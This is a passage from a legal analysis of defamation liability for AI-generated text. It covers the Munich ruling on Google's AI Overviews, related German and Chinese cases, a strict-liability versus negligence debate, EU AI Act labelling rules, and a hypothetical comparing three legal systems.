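The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, which sought to stop Google from saying that they worked with a certain debt collector. For factual claims that seriously damage a reputation, the court had required Google to show that the claims were true, and a handful of anonymous customer reviews wasn't enough. But saying that the publishers worked with a debt collector isn't very damaging, so they had to show that the claim was false, and they hadn't.

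They also wanted to stop the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and pursued debts. The court said that neither summary made this claim and that readers could at most infer it, which the law can't forbid. This looks like a mistake, because the first summary, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with a warning about a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts.

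### The appeal and other German rulings

The Munich order is provisional. A Google spokesperson told The Decoder that the decision was not yet final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), and Tech Times reported the company's plan to appeal on June 12 (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). There seems to be no published decision on an appeal yet.

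Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that several other German courts have moved in the same direction. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false summary, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false. The same year, a Hamburg court applied the law on personal reputation to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty in the law on unfair competition and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm case may settle more than Google's appeal, which concerns a provisional order and so can't reach the Federal Court.

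Vetrugno describes this as convergence, but a Berlin court disagreed with the Munich ruling four days later. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Grünecker, the Berlin judges thought that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and that the search engine only provides the technical framework. The Berlin case concerned trademark and unfair competition claims, so both rulings could stand. But the courts disagree about how an ordinary person understands an AI summary, and a higher court will probably have to settle that.

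### A duty to check before publishing

In the Chinese case, a person published generated text under his own account. The Beijing Internet Court describes the case in *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！* ("AI generation is no excuse"), published on March 31, 2026.

After a livestreamer died, a man posted a video claiming that the streamer had worked 15 hours a day and passed off his antidepressants as throat lozenges. The video also said that a doctor had told the streamer to rest, but his team pressed him to keep streaming. The streamer's management agency sued for 30,000 yuan over the damage to its reputation.

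The man replied that AI had written the script, and he produced a screen recording to prove it. He had asked the AI for a script about the death that would encourage people to look after their health, then asked it to add material from news reports. The AI searched several platforms and revised the text, which he read out in his video. He argued that he had done nothing wrong because the script drew on published articles.

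The court held that someone who publishes generated text has a duty to verify it as far as necessary. The defendant had named no sources, hadn't checked whether they were reliable, and couldn't prove the claims about the long hours and the doctor. Commenters had already begun criticizing the agency. The court ordered him to apologize through his account and pay some compensation, and the judgment is now in effect.

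His recording hurt his defense because it showed him using the script without checking it. The AI's search also made the script look researched when nobody had researched it, much like the link under the Reyes item. The court didn't need to decide whether the company behind the AI was liable too. It also didn't ask whether the man believed the script; he had failed to check it either way.

### Risky agents without intentions

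In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge an AI program's behavior by an objective standard and hold the people and companies behind it to that standard. Much of the law depends on what someone intended, so if AI programs have no intentions, people could otherwise escape liability by letting a program act for them. Under an objective standard, the law could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which means paying for harm no matter how careful one was.

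They discuss defamation in particular. The actual malice rule exists because people who fear lawsuits may stop talking about public affairs. A program isn't exercising anyone's liberty when it writes, and it can't be frightened into silence, so they think it should be compared to a product with a defective design rather than to a reckless journalist. Many parties are involved in supplying a product, and the law can give each of them a reason to make it safer. In the Reyes case, liability would extend to the developer that trained the model to guess and the owner who let it publish accusations that no one had read.

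The objection is that strict liability can deter a company from offering useful answers, even if the program itself can't be deterred. Suppose a developer earns one cent for each answer about local officials, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a successful claim for $5,000. Under strict liability, claims would cost the developer five cents an answer, for a net loss of four cents. It would probably stop answering such questions, even if each answer was worth a dollar to the person asking, because it pays for all the harm but earns only a little of the benefit. Grünecker raises a similar worry that the Munich ruling could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

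The Decoder quotes figures that suggest how much speech might be at stake. In an analysis for the New York Times, the startup Oumi found that 91% of Google's AI summaries were correct, but that the linked sources didn't support 56% of the correct ones. If Google removed every summary that its links didn't support, it would lose correct summaries amounting to about half of the total. It could keep some of them by finding better sources, which would also help readers.

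The objection works best against strict liability for damages, which is only one of the options that Ayres and Balkin consider. A duty of reasonable care would let a developer keep providing answers if it took sensible precautions. Cason took roughly this approach to negligence when she looked at how OpenAI had designed ChatGPT. Goldman warns that this approach can also be expensive, because the parties have to argue about what the industry's standards are and whether they are good enough. The Munich order did not depend on a finding of fault, but it only required Google to stop making particular claims, not to pay for the harm. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

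### The European label

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to warn readers before anyone has to sue. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Text that has been through human review or editorial control is exempt, but only if a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

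A newspaper whose editor reads every AI draft therefore doesn't need the label. Redazione Zero, the Italian site whose publisher accepts responsibility for stories he hasn't read, is a harder case. He could argue that his charter and automated checks amount to editorial control. But if regulators accepted that, the publisher of almost any automated site could avoid the label by writing some rules.

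The Act scheduled this rule to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but under Article 50 it proposed extra time only for AI providers to add machine-readable marks to their output, not for publishers to add labels. So the rule should now be in force.

An AI label doesn't protect a publisher from a claim like the one in Munich, where the court held Google liable for a summary headed "Overview with AI". The Act also doesn't give someone like Reyes compensation. The Munich judges noted that the Act lets people complain to a regulator, in addition to any remedies under national law.

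### Reyes in three countries

Suppose Reyes sues the outlet that published the item about her. The table shows the main issue and what she could win in each country if its courts followed the reasoning above.

| | Main question | What she could win |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Did someone responsible know the item was false, or seriously doubt it? | Damages |
| Germany | Is the item the outlet's own statement, and can the outlet show it is true? | An order to stop, and damages if the outlet was at fault |
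| China | Did the outlet check the item properly? | An apology and damages |

The treasurer would have the most trouble in the United States. She looks after public money, so a court would very likely treat her as a public official, like the city commissioner who sued in *Sullivan*. She would then need to prove actual malice, which would be hard because the owner had never seen the item. He may have known that some of his stories would be false, but under Cason's reasoning that isn't the same as knowing that this one was probably false.

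This puts an owner who reads nothing in a better position than one who reads a draft, doubts it and publishes it anyway. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice. Reyes might win if the owner had switched off a check because it kept finding problems with profitable stories, but she would probably lose if he had never thought about checking.

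Her case would be stronger once she had complained. If the owner read her letter and the neighbouring town's minutes and then let the software publish the accusation again, he would be publishing a story he knew was false. She should write to him at once, say exactly what is wrong and keep a copy. If she had been treasurer of a gardening club, she would probably need to show only negligence. An owner who publishes accusations of theft that nobody has read, when a check costs $10, would struggle to show that he took reasonable care.

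A Chinese court would probably find for her without much difficulty, since the outlet had hardly checked the item. China's Civil Code lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a publisher checked a story reasonably. Three of them count against the outlet: how credible the source was, how badly the story could damage someone's reputation, and how much it would have cost to check.

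In Germany, the outlet couldn't even make Google's argument that it was only helping people find other websites, because it published the item as its own news. The accusation is a factual claim that could ruin her, so the outlet would have to show that it was true. She could get a court order against the outlet without proving fault, but she would need to show at least negligence to get damages.

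If an AI assistant then repeated the item and correctly linked to the outlet, her claim against the assistant's developer would be weaker than the Munich publishers' claim against Google, because the accusation would appear in the linked source and she could sue the outlet that made it. But the developer might still be liable, because the Munich court held that Google had made customers' complaints its own when it turned them into new statements.
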